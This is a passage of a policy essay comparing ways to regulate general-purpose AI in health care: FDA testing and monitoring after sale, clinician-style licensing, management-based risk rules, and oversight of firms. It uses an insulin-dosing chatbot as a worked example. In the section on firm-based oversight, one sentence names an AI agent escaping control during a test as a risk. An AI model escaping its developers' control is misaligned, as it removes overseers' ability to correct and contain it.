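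The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. If it did, the maker could rerun the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. It would compare later results with those from before sale, including after the developer of the underlying model updates it.

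Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a product, frozen months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The argument is a good one for products whose underlying model may change several times a year.

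But the first users bear part of the risk. Suppose a maker tests an insulin adviser in 3,000 conversations and finds no dangerous answers. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the scribe trial, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If the product then has 10,000 conversations a day, it could give ten dangerous answers a day. Clinicians who review a random 1% of conversations would find a dangerous answer about every ten days on average, and about 100 people would have received one in that time. The maker could reduce this number by limiting early sales or by reviewing every conversation in the first weeks.

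Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade in guidance on other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Former FDA commissioner Robert Califf has said that the agency can't oversee AI after sale on its own, according to Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025). Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA has asked how to divide that work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others.

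### Licensing AI like a clinician

The FDA's paper cites three earlier proposals that compare AI with clinicians. The first is by Bakul Patel, who led the FDA's digital health work before joining Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard. Their system would include certification exams, a period of supervised practice like a medical residency, and regular recertification (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). Either the FDA or a new public-private board could grant and withdraw certificates.

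Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a more specific licence in April 2026. Bergman described it in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors:

1. The AI must score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams.
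2. It then works in the clinic under supervision, and clinicians review its cases.
3. If it performs well enough, it gets a licence for defined tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. The licence expires after a year or two unless the regulator renews it.

Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to run the scheme, and states would have to honor its certificates. The exams would probably exclude few leading models, which have done well on such questions for years, so most of the screening would have to happen during the supervised period. Bergman also wants hospitals to test each system on their own patients, because a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results elsewhere.

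The third proposal, by Oscar Freyer and colleagues, is more cautious about timing. TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025) describes clinician-style qualification, in which an agent gains autonomy only after performing safely, as a long-term option. Freyer and colleagues think that voluntary alternatives to normal approval, and approval that adapts to real-world data, are more realistic. They doubt that regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under close supervision, could work on a large scale, because each one takes so much of the regulator's time.

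Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, ask who would be responsible for an AI's mistakes under a related licensing plan. They also question whether medical boards could develop the necessary expertise, and expect that some central regulation would still have to address a model's dangers before anyone uses it. Bergman would place much of the responsibility on the institution deploying the AI, which works for the rural clinic but not for a patient at home.

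### Chatbots outside the tests

The most serious objection to the FDA's version is that it would miss most of the conversations that matter here. Hall Render stresses that the paper is relevant only if a function meets the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA would test the finished device as people will use it, not the model alone. This is sensible because instructions, filters and calculators can change how a model behaves. But if the finished product isn't a device, neither it nor its model would be tested.

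In the four-use example, a firm selling a dedicated insulin adviser would therefore face most of the ten elements, and a firm selling a tool that interprets blood tests would face many of them. The scheme would not cover the toast or the job applications. It would cover the same insulin question in a general chat app only if the FDA decided that the app had a medical intended use. Covington notes that the paper doesn't clarify which generative functions are devices.

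The FDA could settle this separately by applying the definition of a medical device to more chatbots. Legislators could also copy more of medical licensing, which protects patients partly by making it illegal to treat people without a licence, whatever the service is called. Under the same rule, a chatbot that gave individual dosing advice would need a licence regardless of its declared purpose. Legislators would have to define practising medicine clearly enough to exclude an explanation of haemoglobin.

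Some of these ideas have reached state politics. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an advocacy group, would base licences on an AI's role, from informational to autonomous, and on the condition involved, from preventive care to critical illness. According to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*, companies that make clinical agents would prefer a single national licence because state-by-state approval slows them down.

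### Regulating how firms manage risk

Coglianese and Crum propose management-based regulation, which would require a firm to write a plan for identifying its models' risks, set up procedures to control them, monitor the results and keep correcting the plan. The regulator would assess how well the firm does this, without first having to classify the product.

The argument for this position is partly that the alternatives, prescriptive rules and performance standards, suit general-purpose models poorly. Prescriptive rules, which tell developers how to build a model, would require regulators to foresee uses that surprise even the developers. A small change in the training data can also change how a model behaves, so a rule about design may not secure the result the regulator wants. Performance standards require a problem that can be defined and measured in advance. They can suit a product that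 recommends insulin doses, but a standard for doses wouldn't cover the next dangerous use that people find for a general assistant. Firms may also learn to score well on the tests without reducing the problem.

Liability avoids the need to predict harm, because a court looks at what happened. But it applies only after the harm, and a patient injured by an overdose would have to show who caused it. Coglianese and Crum still want liability used alongside other measures, though they worry that very strict liability would also discourage beneficial uses.

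For the chat app with ten million conversations a week, a management-based rule might work like this:

1. The provider studies how people use the app and finds about 10,000 insulin questions a week.
2. It passes these questions to a dose calculator that uses a plan from the patient's own clinician.
3. Each month, independent clinicians check a sample of the answers, and users can report mistakes.
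4. If errors increase, the provider changes the app and records what it did.

The provider would do much less about toasts, because its own study would show that little can go wrong with them. It would also look at job rankings and blood tests, even if its terms of service exclude them. A programme costing $20 million a year would cost the provider about 4 cents per conversation. A provider with only 10,000 conversations a week would pay about $38 per conversation for the same programme, so smaller firms would need lighter duties. Coglianese and Crum would adjust the level of scrutiny to a tool's capabilities and the risks around it.

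An obvious worry is that a firm can write an impressive plan and then avoid looking for problems. Coglianese and Crum answer that government inspectors or independent auditors should check both the plan and its implementation, with emergency audits for dangerous defects. The auditors would have to choose their samples carefully. If they read 400 of the app's conversations at random, there would be a 67% chance that none concerned insulin:

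0.999^400 ≈ 0.67

If they first searched for insulin questions and read 200 of them, an error rate of 5% would give them about ten wrong answers to examine. They would therefore need the right to search the provider's records as well as read its reports.

Coglianese and Crum say that management-based regulation has proved effective elsewhere, but they don't give results. Such rules have required US meat and poultry plants since the late 1990s to identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits there and monitor them. Several states have also required factories to plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. The record is mixed. The economist Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories under the state laws reduced their toxic releases more than others did, although the effect seemed to fade after about six years. BP's Texas City refinery was subject to a federal management-based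 rule when an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005.

Bennear's result is consistent with Coglianese and Crum's warning that firms' efforts may slacken without constant attention from regulators. To provide that attention, regulators would need money, technical staff and good leadership, which is a lot to expect of an AI Office with 38 people working on safety.

### Overseeing the firm itself

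A regulator could go further and decide whether a company is fit to develop or sell AI at all. The FDA tried a version of this with medical software. Its precertification pilot began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Verily, and explored whether the agency could assess a firm's safety culture and quality practices once and then review its products more lightly. The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such an approach would need a change in the law.

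*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies. A company's spending on AI research could determine whether the rules cover it. The argument is strongest for dangers that arise inside a company before it sells a product, when rules based on use have nothing to classify. Examples include the theft of a powerful model and an agent escaping control during a test.

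California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly follows this approach. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, but they don't need the state's permission to operate.

Under firm-based rules, the provider of the chat app would have the same status for all four uses, and nobody would pay for a separate check on toasts. How well the rules protected the insulin patient would depend on what the regulator examined, since a company can have excellent cybersecurity without ever testing the insulin doses its app gives. SB 53 would do little for this patient. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single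 incident, so even a thousand overdoses wouldn't count if they happened separately.

Judging the firm can miss bad products, because good companies sometimes sell them and a small company may sell a dangerous one while staying below every threshold. Supporters can reply that oversight of firms needn't replace checks on products. The precertification pilot, for example, envisaged lighter review for many products rather than none. Enforcement could still be difficult. If a regulator withdrew a company's authorisation because of its app's answers about insulin, people who used the app to write toasts would lose access too. The threat of withdrawal may not be credible for a product with hundreds of millions of users, so the regulator would also need smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on particular functions.

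### Comparing the four

| What the regulator assesses | Cost for trivial uses | Protection in critical uses | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Low once someone has sorted the scenarios | Good if a deployer knows the user, weak in a chat app | Difficult, because small changes in the facts can change the tier |
| Competence, in the FDA's version | None outside device law | Strong for medical devices, none for other chatbots | Fairly easy before sale, harder afterwards |
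| Risk management | A fixed cost, small per use for large providers | Potentially good in any use the firm looks for | Easy to check that a plan exists, hard to check that it works |
| The firm | A fixed cost, mostly for large companies | Indirect, and weak for individual errors | Few firms to watch, but hard to punish severely |

Risk management looks the most promising of the four for the patient at home, because it can apply to a general chat app without anyone first deciding that the app is a medical device. Providers would find the insulin questions this way, but they would still need a standard for the answers, which the FDA's tests could supply. A regulator could require large providers to search for critical uses and pass the competence tests for any they find, even if their terms exclude those uses. This would still leave out small providers and people who run a downloaded model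 on their own computer.

None of the four proposals has had a full trial on general-purpose AI. Scenario assessment is established in climate research, but no regulator uses it to set AI tiers. Parts of the competence approach already exist. Device makers run clinical studies, and Utah has passed a law that, according to Penn LDI, allows AI to prescribe some drugs. A Penn LDI commentary urges caution even about letting AI refill stable, long-term medication, because that would give a machine authority that people earn through years of training and supervised practice.

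Risk management has the longest record, though mostly in factories and food plants. The AI Act's risk-management duties wouldn't require the provider of an ordinary chat app that excludes medical uses to check whether users ask about insulin. Firm-based oversight has been tried in an unfinished FDA pilot and, since January 2026, under a California law that is too recent to show whether it reduces harm.
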